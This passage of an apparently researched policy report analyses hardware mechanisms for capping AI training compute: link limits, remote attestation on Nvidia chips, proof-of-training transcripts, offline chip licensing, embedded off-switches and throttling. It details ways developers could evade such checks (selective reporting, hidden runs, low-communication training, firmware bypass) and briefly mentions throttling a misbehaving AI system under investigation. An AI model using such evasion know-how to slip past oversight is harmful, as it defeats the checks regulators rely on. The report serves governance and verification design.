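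With the strong compression used for Covenant-72B, every participant downloads every other participant's update, so the size of each download grows with the number of participants. For a 400-billion-parameter model trained in 256 groups, each group would have to download about 2.8 TB per round, more than the 1.6 TB of the ordinary exchange.

Epoch AI still considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier runs. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade.

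That forecast is less reassuring about link limits than it seems. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that pool computers over the internet from large cloud companies that connect several of their own clusters. Epoch AI's doubt about gathering chips applies to the communities, whereas link limits target companies and governments that already own tens of thousands of chips, often in one building. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to ignore internet-style training because they can build better data centres, but a limit on links would give these companies a reason to train that way.

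Distance alone does little to hinder such companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. A rule that only limited the size of each site would therefore not prevent a large run.

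### Reinforcement learning needs less communication

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers takes up much of the total computing time, and chips working on different answers don't need to communicate with each other while they do it.

A group of chips that only generates answers needs a copy of the current weights and sends back text. At one byte per weight, the 400-billion-parameter model in the example takes up 400 GB. This fits in a pod of eight chips, which could receive a new copy in 50 seconds at 1 GB/s per chip. Epoch AI reports that developers often let the generating chips use weights that are two to five updates old, so that the chips can keep generating while new weights arrive.

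Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating answers used four times as much computation as the machines updating the weights. So only about a fifth of the computation needed the fast links that ordinary training needs, and a developer could do that fifth in one large pod or with a low-communication method.

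Much tighter limits would still slow this down. At Lucid Computing's 125 MB/s per rack, a new copy of the weights takes 53 minutes to arrive, and at the 1 MB/s per server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, it takes more than four days. But both proposals have to let operators load models, and any exception for loading would need a limit on how often operators can use it.

Reinforcement learning also has to start from a capable pretrained model, so a link limit could still restrain a developer who doesn't have such a model. It would do much less against other developers, and Epoch AI expects much of the computation in very large future clusters to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data.

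### How long a link limit stays useful

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports limits on computation in general but calls the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable". It cites progress in low-communication training and the difficulty of detecting a run that a developer has split into pieces. It recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track total computation.

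The case for keeping the limits is that they can be useful without being absolute, if they make forbidden training slower, more expensive and easier to notice. If 256 groups do need three times the computation, the 107-day run in the example would take about 320 days, or the developer would need three times as many chips. At early-2024 cloud prices, the extra computation for a run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. That would deter most companies, though probably not a government that considered the model vital.

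If the chips are all in one large data centre, a longer training run gives inspectors more time to find it. But low-communication training lets a developer use many smaller sites, which are harder to spot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud providers.

A regulator could tighten the limit in response. At 125 MB/s for a whole rack, the 1.6 TB exchange takes more than three and a half hours, or 128 seconds per step when spread over 100 steps. That is still over 40 times as long as the computing. Using 500 local steps and four-bit numbers would reduce it to about twice the computing time, though DeepMind has tested these only on much smaller models. The regulator could not tighten the limit much further, because Lucid Computing's busiest legitimate workload already needs 30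 to 60 MB/s. Lucid's design would then depend mainly on the random router.

For the looser limit of 1 GB/s per chip, the evidence on balance supports the sceptics. That limit allows far more bandwidth than these methods need, so the remaining protection comes from the limited memory of small pods and the unknown penalty for using hundreds of groups.

A frontier-scale experiment could measure how much extra computation divided training needs. It would train one model in several hundred groups, each no bigger than the permitted pod and connected at the permitted speed, train another in the ordinary way on the same data, and compare the computation each needs to reach the same quality. If the divided run needs only 10 or 20 per cent more, a fixed set would delay a determined developer by weeks and would hardly justify redesigning a chip. If it needs three times as much, and the penalty keeps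 growing with the number of groups, the limit could delay each run by most of a year. A smaller test would keep the model at about 10 billion parameters and raise the number of groups from eight to several hundred. It couldn't show what happens at frontier scale, but it would measure the effect of adding groups, which is the weakest extrapolation in the argument.

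## Remote attestation and what it can prove about a training run

Low-communication training weakens any limit on links, so a regulator who wants to cap training runs also needs to know how much computation each run uses. The developer can report a figure, but a rival government has little reason to believe it. Remote attestation offers stronger evidence. A chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, and anyone with the right certificates can check the signature remotely. Current chips can prove that they are genuine and have loaded approved firmware. Together with the server's main processor, they can also prove which program started, but not yet how much computation a training run used.

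### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia built attestation into its AI chips for commercial reasons. Companies want to run private models on rented machines without letting the machine's owner read them. They can do this in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates code and data even from the operator. They first need proof that the machine provides one, and attestation supplies it. Nvidia has published few details of how this works, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its software (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

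Remote attestation starts with a unique secret key that Nvidia burns into each H100 at the factory. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which verifiers use to check signatures made with the secret key. Only one security processor inside the H100 can access the secret key, so a counterfeit chip can't produce a real chip's signatures.

Each time the chip starts, permanent code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the next piece in the same way, which keeps the owner from loading their own firmware. The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Measuring catches things the signature check can miss, such as an old version with a flaw found after Nvidia signed it. The chip then combines its secret key with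 the firmware measurements to derive a second key for signing the reports, so different firmware produces a different signing key.

The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip has to include in its signed report. Otherwise the owner could save one good report, change the firmware, and send the same report for years.

The H100's attestation report can hold 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The chip signs the report so that the owner can't edit the measurements without detection before they reach the verifier. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might if keys were stolen.

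Finally, the verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of approved measurements for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. A genuine chip with the wrong firmware or settings fails this check.

Attestation of Nvidia chips depends on trusting Nvidia, which installs the keys, signs the firmware and publishes the approved values. Much of the firmware is secret, so a verifier can confirm that a chip runs firmware Nvidia approved but can't check that firmware for flaws or hidden functions. That may be enough for a bank that rents GPUs, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't accept an American company's assurance alone.

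A compute cap also changes who the adversary is. Commercial customers use attestation to check a machine that somebody else owns. Under a cap, a regulator uses it to check the owner, who chooses the programs and has physical access to the chips for years. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe it.

### From a genuine chip to a total in FLOP

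A successful attestation supports the claim "this is a genuine H100 with approved firmware". Proposals for compute caps often need a much stronger claim, such as "this training run used no more than 10^25 FLOP". Even the intermediate claim, "this program ran on this chip", needs more evidence than the GPU's report.

The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, but the developer's program starts on the server's main processor. Intel and AMD processors can put a program in a protected virtual machine, measure the software loaded at launch, and sign their own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a verifier combines the Intel processor's report with the GPU's. The GPU releases the session's encryption keys only after both reports pass.

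Together, the two reports show what software the protected machine started with, but much less about what that software did next. If the developer loads a standard training program that reads the model size and number of steps from a separate file, the launch measurement is the same whether the program trains a small model for an hour or a huge one for three months. To tell these runs apart, the verifier needs a program that accepts only approved settings or keeps a signed log of the settings it used.

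The claim about total FLOP is harder still to prove because it covers thousands of chips over several months. Suppose the developer of the earlier 90-day run to 10^26 FLOP submits reports from only 3,000 of its 32,000 chips. Even if every report gives an exact count of operations, the reported total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than ten although all the signatures are valid. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting.

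A verifier could close the gap with four additions.

**Counters.** O'Gara and colleagues describe meters that record clock cycles or other signs of activity, with the chip signing the readings. A meter can also trigger a limit, but for attestation it only has to give a correct reading, so the owner must not be able to reset it. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as a weak defence against someone determined to cheat, because firmware interfaces give access to them.

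A count of operations isn't enough to identify training, because a year of answering chatbot requests can use as much computation as a large training run. Software can often tell the difference from power use, network traffic and activity inside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs in cooperative data centres, but the survey found no systematic test against developers who disguise their work. A signed log would be better evidence because it would connect the counts to a particular model. It could contain hashes of the weights at the start and end of the run, along with the chips used and the times. If the starting weights came from an earlier run, the verifier would need that run's log too.

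**Links between chips.** Chips that check one another's identity, as in a fixed set, could also sign a record of the chips they connect to. A chip missing from the developer's report would then appear in its neighbours' records. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip, so that only chips with the right keys could join a run, but they note that a few compromised chips could still carry averaged gradients between clusters that appear to be separate. Low-communication training makes this easier because so little data has to pass between the clusters.

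Even perfect records would expose only chips that are connected to a reported one. A developer could run a second, unconnected cluster and carry the weights across on a disk. The verifier therefore needs an independent list of the developer's chips, compiled from sales records and inspections, to know when a report is missing. It has to treat a missing report as a violation, because an H100's owner can turn off the chip's protected mode and the chip computes just as well without it.

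The first three additions are engineering problems that a chipmaker could work on alone. Every other part of the evidence depends on the list, which needs cooperation from manufacturers, resellers and governments.

### What current chips support

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, repeats a 2025 statement that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support using several GPUs at once. Nvidia's documents show that this is out of date, but the larger point behind it still holds.

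| System | GPUs in one protected environment | Are the links between GPUs encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | Not applicable |
| H100 or H200 server, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | No |
| B200 or B300 server | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | Yes |

Nvidia's announcement says that in Protected PCIe mode, one protected virtual machine includes eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and that attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to make them faster. The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware on those links, and Nvidia says that its B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues had expected that future chips might need such hardware for commercial reasons, and it could also help verify which chips take part in a run.

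*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) provides some independent evidence for this. On a B300 server, two GPUs in a protected virtual machine exchanged data at 510 GB/s. Yin and Wang also started protected virtual machines with four GPUs and saw healthy links, but a software problem kept them from running a computing test. Another bug kept them from testing all eight GPUs.

The newest system, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected environment to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's technical overview of the Rubin platform describes encrypted links among these chips and an attestation service that also covers the rack's network cards. Nvidia's product page lists the rack as in full production. The overview lists the Grace CPU in the older GB200 racks as having no confidential computing, so those racks lack the CPU's half of the arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe.

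A frontier training run uses far more chips than one rack holds. The 32,768 chips in the earlier example would fill 4,096 eight-GPU servers or 456 racks of 72. If each rack attests separately, the verifier receives 456 valid reports but still has to find out whether any racks went unreported and which racks worked on the same model. Yin and Wang did not test the networks between servers.

Attestation also leaves a gap inside the server. On the B300, the program that sets up the switches between GPUs runs outside the protected machine. A customer can see that the links are healthy but can't verify that program or the routing tables it writes, which determine where traffic may go. This is a limited risk for a cloud customer but a more serious one for a regulator, who would rely on those links to establish which chips took part in a training run.

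Speed is a smaller obstacle. In Yin and Wang's tests, matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed in confidential mode. Data transfer between the main processor and the GPU fell from 55 GB/s to 11 GB/s. This reduced the output of language models by 13 to 27 per cent in several tests, though changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one of them. The tests covered inference, not training, and training across many servers would probably send more data over this slower path.

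### Saved weights and training transcripts

A verifier could also check a run after it has finished, without requiring the chip to recognise what it is computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme with three parts. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps enough records to prove how training produced those weights. Somebody monitors the chip supply so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of chips.

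The chip would save a hash of the weights, since the weights take up too much space. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but a developer can't later find a different set of weights that produces the same hash. An inspector picks chips at random, reads the saved hashes, and asks the developer to account for each. The developer answers with a training transcript, which contains the training data, the settings and a series of full snapshots from the run. If a chip took part in a secret run, its log will contain a hash that the developer can't account for with any declared transcript.

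The inspector does not need to visit many chips. If a hidden run used 10 per cent of a developer's chips, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those chips 96 per cent of the time. If it used 1 per cent, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. These figures assume that the sample comes from a complete list of chips, which is why Shavit's scheme includes the supply chain.

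But a developer could also invent a transcript, for example to present a long run as a short one or to claim that the weights came from harmless data. The verifier therefore needs a proof of training, which is evidence that the declared steps produced the declared weights. Shavit's version builds on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. Applying the recorded data and settings to one snapshot should produce the next. The verifier picks a few intervals between snapshots, repeats the training in each, and compares the result with the snapshot recorded at the end of that interval.

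Jia and colleagues designed their method to show that somebody did the work of training a model, but enforcing a compute cap requires evidence that the developer did no more work than it declared. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, call the result its starting point, and submit a transcript of only the last 10^25 FLOP, and every interval in that transcript would pass. To prevent this, the verifier must require that the first snapshot either cont
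ains random numbers generated by an agreed method or comes from another run with its own transcript.

Checking a large run takes a lot of storage and computing time. A full snapshot of the 400-billion-parameter model used earlier takes up 6.4 TB. If the developer saves 1,000 snapshots during a run of 10^26 FLOP, they take up 6.4 petabytes, and 1,000 chips need about three days to repeat each interval. Saving 10,000 snapshots shortens each repeat to seven hours but requires 64 petabytes of storage. Repeating 60 random intervals would then take 17 days and give a verifier a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who had faked one interval in 20.

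When a verifier repeats training to check a developer's account of it, the result won't match the original exactly. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and small differences grow over many steps. The verifier has to allow some mismatch, and a developer could try to hide false steps within that allowance.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed certain rules and reveals nothing else about it, so nobody would have to repeat the work or see the transcript. But the developer has to express the training as an enormous set of equations and do extra cryptographic work for all of them. If this took only 1,000 times as much computation as the training, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take almost 250 years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Shavit rejected these proofs as too inefficient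 at this scale. He suggested that the two sides instead agree to run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust.

The protocols have made limited progress since 2023, according to that survey, which in April 2026 still classed proof of training as plausible but without a working prototype. The hardware for running the checks has improved more. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20 TB of GPU memory, enough to hold the full training state of the 400-billion-parameter model in one protected environment. Even at the H100's effective rate, 72 chips could repeat one of the 10,000 intervals in four days, and Rubin chips are much faster. A few such racks could serve as Shavit's neutral cluster if both sides trusted Nvidia's hardware.

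### Checking a run without seeing the model

A training transcript contains the data, methods and weights that a competitor would want to steal. A developer would be reluctant to give it to its own government, and far more reluctant to give it to a foreign inspector. A rival could work out how close the developer is to finishing a new model from just the number of chips and hours used. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments monitor citizens and suppress legitimate work.

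The usual reply is that the verifier doesn't need to see any of this. To enforce a cap, it may only need to know whether the run stayed below the limit. The developer and verifier could write a checking program together and run it in a trusted execution environment, where it would output only a signed yes or no. Before sending the encrypted transcript, the developer would use attestation to confirm that the machine is running the agreed program. The verifier would use the same attestation to confirm that nobody had substituted a program that always answers yes.

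This is convincing for a total in FLOP, because a program short enough for both sides to read line by line can add up the signed counts and compare the sum with a threshold. A more complicated question needs a more complicated program, which has more places to hide a leak. For example, a program that checks whether the training data includes material on weapons has to read the data, because a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed. O'Gara and colleagues note that in some arrangements only some of the GPUs handle the training data, so the verifier would also need to know which ones to check.

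Yes-or-no answers can still leak a lot if the verifier can ask many questions. By moving the threshold each time, a regulator could use 20 answers to narrow the total to a millionth of its original range. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the threshold and the number of questions in advance.

The protected environment can also leak information. Gu and colleagues found that, on the H100, the headers of some messages between the processor and the GPU were unencrypted, and that the duration of large transfers could indicate their size. These leaks could help a cloud operator infer what a customer is doing, though they didn't expose the weights. The risk is smaller on a neutral cluster that both sides supervise.

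If the answer is negative, the developer may say that a counter failed or that the program double-counted a restarted job, and a "no" alone cannot settle the dispute. Someone would have to examine the records more closely, so an agreement needs to specify who may do this and how much they may see. Governments that cannot agree on these terms beforehand are unlikely to agree on them once someone has been accused of cheating.

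Protecting privacy is easier than detecting omitted training runs, because a developer that wants to prove its compliance has good reason to help with privacy. A dishonest developer can give the checking program an accurate transcript of one permitted run and leave out a second run. The program would correctly confirm that the first run was permitted, and only the hashes on the remaining chips could reveal the omission.

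## Metering chips and switching them off when a licence expires

An owner can defeat attestation by leaving some chips out of the report. Offline licensing removes much of the benefit of doing this, because a chip without a current licence stops or slows down. A licence is a signed message that lets one chip do a set amount of work. "Offline" means the chip needs no network connection, so the owner could carry the licence to it on a storage drive. Licensing gives an authority strong control over who can use chips and for how long, but much less control over the size of a training run, because each chip counts only its own work.

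### How a licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a procedure with five steps:

1. The chip generates a new random number. Its owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and grants an allowance.
3. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The chip checks the signature and checks that the number matches.
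4. The chip adds the allowance to a counter and starts working. Each operation reduces the counter by one.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner loads another licence.

As in attestation, the random number prevents the owner from using one licence twice. The signature prevents the owner from forging a licence. A chip needs only the authority's public key to check a signature, so an attacker who opened the chip would not find a key that could sign new licences.

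The scheme relies on licence expiry because an authority has no dependable way to send a chip an "off" command. A thief could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio signals, but the licence would still expire.

### RAND's scheme and Intel's precedent

Two reports proposed licences for AI chips in January 2024. CNAS wanted its security module to check that a chip's firmware and operating licence were both up to date. The RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, which also introduced the fixed set, went further. O'Gara and colleagues summarise its scheme as having three parts: the licence, a meter that counts use, and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out.

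The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data sent over the links, energy, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Counting several of these makes tampering harder, because an attacker has to keep all the readings consistent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already tracks most of them, so a manufacturer would mainly have to add logic that compares the readings with the licence's maximum. The survey calls this the cheapest kind of meter, but also the easiest to tamper with.

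The throttle could stop the chip completely or only slow it down. A lower rate gives more protection. At 1 per cent of normal speed, 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000 at full speed, and would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the effective rate used earlier. At 20 per cent, they would need only 145 days.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a chip licensing system already on the market. Intel sells some server processors with certain features locked, and customers pay to unlock them. According to TechPowerUp, the locked features include a security feature and an accelerator for data analysis, and customers can buy a one-time activation.

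Intel's scheme is a weak precedent for a compute cap, though. The locked features are extras, and the processor works without them. A one-time activation doesn't expire, so Intel doesn't need to keep the customer dependent on renewals. A customer who breaks the lock also gains little beyond saving the fee. Rohlf (2024), a security practitioner, compares chip licensing to the digital locks on films and games, which use similar technology. He expects adversaries to spend far more on breaking a chip licence than anyone spends on unlocking an iPhone.

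### A version for chips already in use

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, ideally as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days at an A100's clock speed of 1.41 GHz. Petrie chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they closely track time in use. They measure computation less well, because the clock keeps running while a chip waits for data.

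In this version, the chip normally records the highest licence number it has accepted, instead of using a random number, and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. The authority can therefore issue licences in advance, which is convenient but lets an owner stockpile them. An owner with six months of unused licences could ignore a pause for six months. Petrie suggests that the authority issue more licences only after receiving attested proof that the chip has used its old ones.

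The design needs three features in the chip:

- **Firmware verification.** The signature check at start-up stops the owner from loading firmware that has no licence check.
- **Rollback protection.** The chip keeps a permanent record of the oldest firmware version it may run. Otherwise the owner could reinstall a genuine version from before the licence check existed.
- **Secure non-volatile memory.** This memory keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't rewrite it. It holds the chip's ID and the record of used licences.

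Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure memory, since it has to store the minimum firmware version somewhere, but he doesn't know how much is free. If the memory consists of fuses that the chip can blow only once, there may be just tens or hundreds of unused bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, a chip in service for five years could take a new licence only every 18 days. If there isn't enough memory, Petrie suggests having the chip generate a random number each time it starts, as in the procedure above.

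Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that the firmware could be deployed within a year. He expected a more secure version in hardware to take two to four years. He thought the firmware would be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its graphics cards in 2021, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise what kind of program it was running.

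The one-year estimate is plausible for writing the code, though Petrie acknowledged that he lacked the non-public details of the chips. A manufacturer would also have to agree to sign the firmware, and owners of existing chips would have to install it. Petrie suggested making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development and cited an assessment that had found no working prototypes, so the estimate remains untested.

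The main weakness of a firmware licence is that thousands of chips run the same code. As Rohlf points out, a flaw that lets an owner bypass the check on one chip would let them bypass it on all the others with almost no extra effort, and the manufacturer can't easily patch chips that an adversary holds.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches address this weakness by replacing the single licence check per chip with thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own counter. It also does a small job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block's counter reaches zero, that job stops and the chip's results are no longer reliable. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the circuits around them.

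The blocks can be small because checking a signature takes only about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a little for the other parts, Petrie arrives at about 40,000 transistors per block:

40,000 transistors × 10,000 blocks = 4 × 10^8 transistors

4 × 10^8 ÷ (8 × 10^10 transistors in an H100) = 0.5 per cent

Rohlf objects that any chip area used for governance could have held more computing cores. The loss is minor, at about half a per cent of the chip, although Petrie concedes that fitting thousands of blocks around a chip's other circuits could complicate the design. His figures come from published circuits, not a working chip.

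Renewing the licences would take a lot of work, even though the blocks take up little chip area. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kB of random numbers. At his suggested 128 bits per number, that covers only about 600 blocks, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kB. An owner of 100,000 such chips would send 16 GB at every renewal, and the authority would have to return a billion signed licences. If the licences lasted a day, the authority would have to sign more than 11,000 a second for this one owner. Ordinary servers could do that, but Petrie also wants the authority to keep its signing keys in specialised secure hardware, which would have to produce every signature.

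Owners may also object to the outgoing data. Some data centres are cut off from the internet to protect secrets, and Petrie notes that their operators may worry that a chip could covertly leak information through its random numbers.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

Switching a chip off also stops every harmless job running on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton University study from July 2026, tested ways to slow AI programs while leaving other work largely unaffected. Its four main controls restrict the chip's memory system. Three act on the L2 cache, a pool of fast memory shared by the whole chip, and one on the smaller memory beside each computing core.

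The researchers simulated an A100 and ran the main calculations of language-model inference on it. In inference, the chip first processes all the words of a prompt together (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). The table shows how much speed was lost when the researchers cut a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or made a delay eight times longer. The number of flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit, indicates how much hardware each control adds.

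| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Slower L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer memory ports beside each core | 63% | 17% | None |

The added hardware is negligible for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The controls also work quickly. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second at 1.41 GHz (the study gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error). Six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, lost far less speed than the language models, except under the control that switches off computing cores, which slowed nearly everything alike.

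The study did not test training. Training relies on large matrix multiplications that resemble prefill more than decode, so a smaller cache might slow it considerably and a longer delay might hardly matter, but this is a guess until someone measures it. Even an 80 per cent loss of speed would only stretch the 29-day run on 100,000 chips to 145 days. The researchers meant the controls for a different use, slowing down a misbehaving AI system while people investigate. They left open what would trigger the controls, and an expired licence could be one trigger.

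### One run or a hundred

Unlike limits on links, licensing constrains training runs that need little communication, because their chips use up their allowances like any others. But the counters don't show which chips are working together.

Suppose that an authority licenses 100,000 chips for 30 days. (This is illustrative arithmetic and comes from none of the proposals.) At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, they can perform:

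100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The owner could use all of this on one training run of 10^26 FLOP, or divide the chips into groups of 1,000 and do a hundred separate runs of 10^24 FLOP each. In both cases, the counter on every chip records about 10^21 FLOP.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that giving each chip a finite budget ensures that large runs need renewed permission. That depends on the number of chips. With 100,000 chips, a budget of 10^21 FLOP each is enough to reach 10^26 FLOP without any renewal. If each budget lasted only a day, the owner would need about 29 renewals, which would give the authority many chances to refuse, but it couldn't learn from the counters whether it had a reason to.

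The authority could instead limit the size of a run by limiting the total computation it licenses to each owner. A run can't use more computation than the chips' licences allow in total, so an owner whose licences add up to less than 10^26 FLOP can't reach that figure with those chips. This works well for small owners, because 1,000 chips can perform only about 10^24 FLOP a month and the authority would have years to notice an attempt at a larger run. But 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Keeping their yearly total under 10^26 FLOP would leave them idle for 11 months out of 12, even if the owner used them only for inference.

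Counting link traffic as well reveals little about how many chips share a training run, because with standard averaging each copy of the model sends almost the same amount of data per step whether there are a hundred copies or a thousand.

To enforce a cap on a training run, the hardware would need information about which work belongs to that run, which can be provided in several ways.

**Run identifiers.** The authority could license a named run with its own compute total, and chips could refuse to exchange data with chips assigned to a different run. A developer could still save the weights from one run and load them into another, so the identifier would have to stay attached to the weights. Petrie suggests that later versions of his blocks might accept licences valid only for specific model weights or approved workloads, but he gives no design for this.

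**Linked counters.** Each set of weights could carry a record of all the computation that went into it. When chips combine two sets, they would combine the records too. Simply adding the records would count some training twice if both sets came from the same earlier model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, trains two copies of it with another 2 × 10^25 each, and merges them. Each copy's record shows 4 × 10^25, so adding the records gives 8 × 10^25, but the true total is 6 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says designs with a separate guarantee processor could avoid this double counting, because the processor would observe all the data entering and leaving the chip.

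If the 100,000 chips were in pods of 1,024 with slow links between pods, a 30-day licence would allow each pod about 10^24 FLOP. A run confined to one pod would need a renewal to exceed this. Low-communication training across several pods would weaken this limit.

Run identifiers and linked counters need far more than a block that counts down to zero, because the chip has to recognise weights and track where they came from. Licensing without these features is better suited to rules about who uses chips and where, which apply regardless of how many training runs the chips perform. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends licensing to keep exported chips from prohibited users or countries.

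### When the lawful authority withholds a licence

The authority that signs the licences could disable a hospital's chips as well as stolen ones. It would not need to issue a new command, because the chips stop working if it doesn't sign a new licence before the old one expires. Petrie leaves the choice of authority open, and mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates.

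Coercion is the most obvious abuse. A government that signs licences for chips in another country could delay renewals during a trade dispute, or hint that it might. If the licences last 30 days, the other country has at most a month to give in or find other chips. A government could also refuse renewals to a domestic company or news organisation it dislikes, and present the refusal as an ordinary safety decision. Countries that fear this have a strong reason to buy chips without a licence check, even if they have no interest in training dangerous models.

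Mistakes could do similar damage. If an authority wrongly refused one chip in 10,000, each renewal would stop ten chips in a cluster of 100,000, enough to stall an ordinary training run. Petrie also warns that a flaw in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, and that losing every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently.

Power cuts are a particular problem for essential services. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance. A chip with the firmware version could restart on a spare licence. A chip with embedded blocks would generate new random numbers, so its owner would have to reach the authority before the chip could do anything. After a storm that cut off both electricity and communications, a hospital's undamaged AI systems could stay off because of a licensing rule.

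Petrie's remedy is to make licences last for days and to prepare emergency routes for delivering them, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. He also recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Longer licences protect users from outages, but they also delay any halt. If 100,000 chips had all just received week-long licences, they could perform another 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP after the authority stopped signing. With 30-day licences, they could complete the whole run of 10^26 FLOP.

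Restricting the scheme to high-end AI chips for data centres would limit the damage. O'Gara and colleagues report that these made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. A hospital's computers, scanners and phones would not be affected. The authority could also give small owners much longer licences. A hospital group with 200 chips could hold a licence for a full year, during which the chips could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of 10^26.

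Petrie would have a regulator approve the licences and the manufacturer distribute them from its existing servers. A manufacturer that approved licences itself might avoid refusing anyone for fear of bad publicity. This division prevents the manufacturer from approving a licence by accident, but it does not stop a regulator from refusing one unfairly. The usual proposal for preventing unfair refusals is to divide the signing power among several parties.

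Slowing chips instead of stopping them is of limited help. At 20 per cent of normal speed, a hospital could keep its most urgent services running, but a large training run would also continue. At 1 per cent, the run would be impractical, but most of the hospital's AI services would be unusable too. Princeton's selective controls would spare scientific and graphics programs, but they slow language-model inference, which a hospital's AI assistant relies on.

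Many hospitals would also rent computing from a cloud company, whose chips might do medical work one week and train a model the next. If the authority gave these chips a year's licence, it would also be permitting a very large training run. To stop the run without cutting off the hospital, it would need to know which chips were doing which job, and a counter on each chip doesn't show that.

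## Requiring several parties to approve a training run

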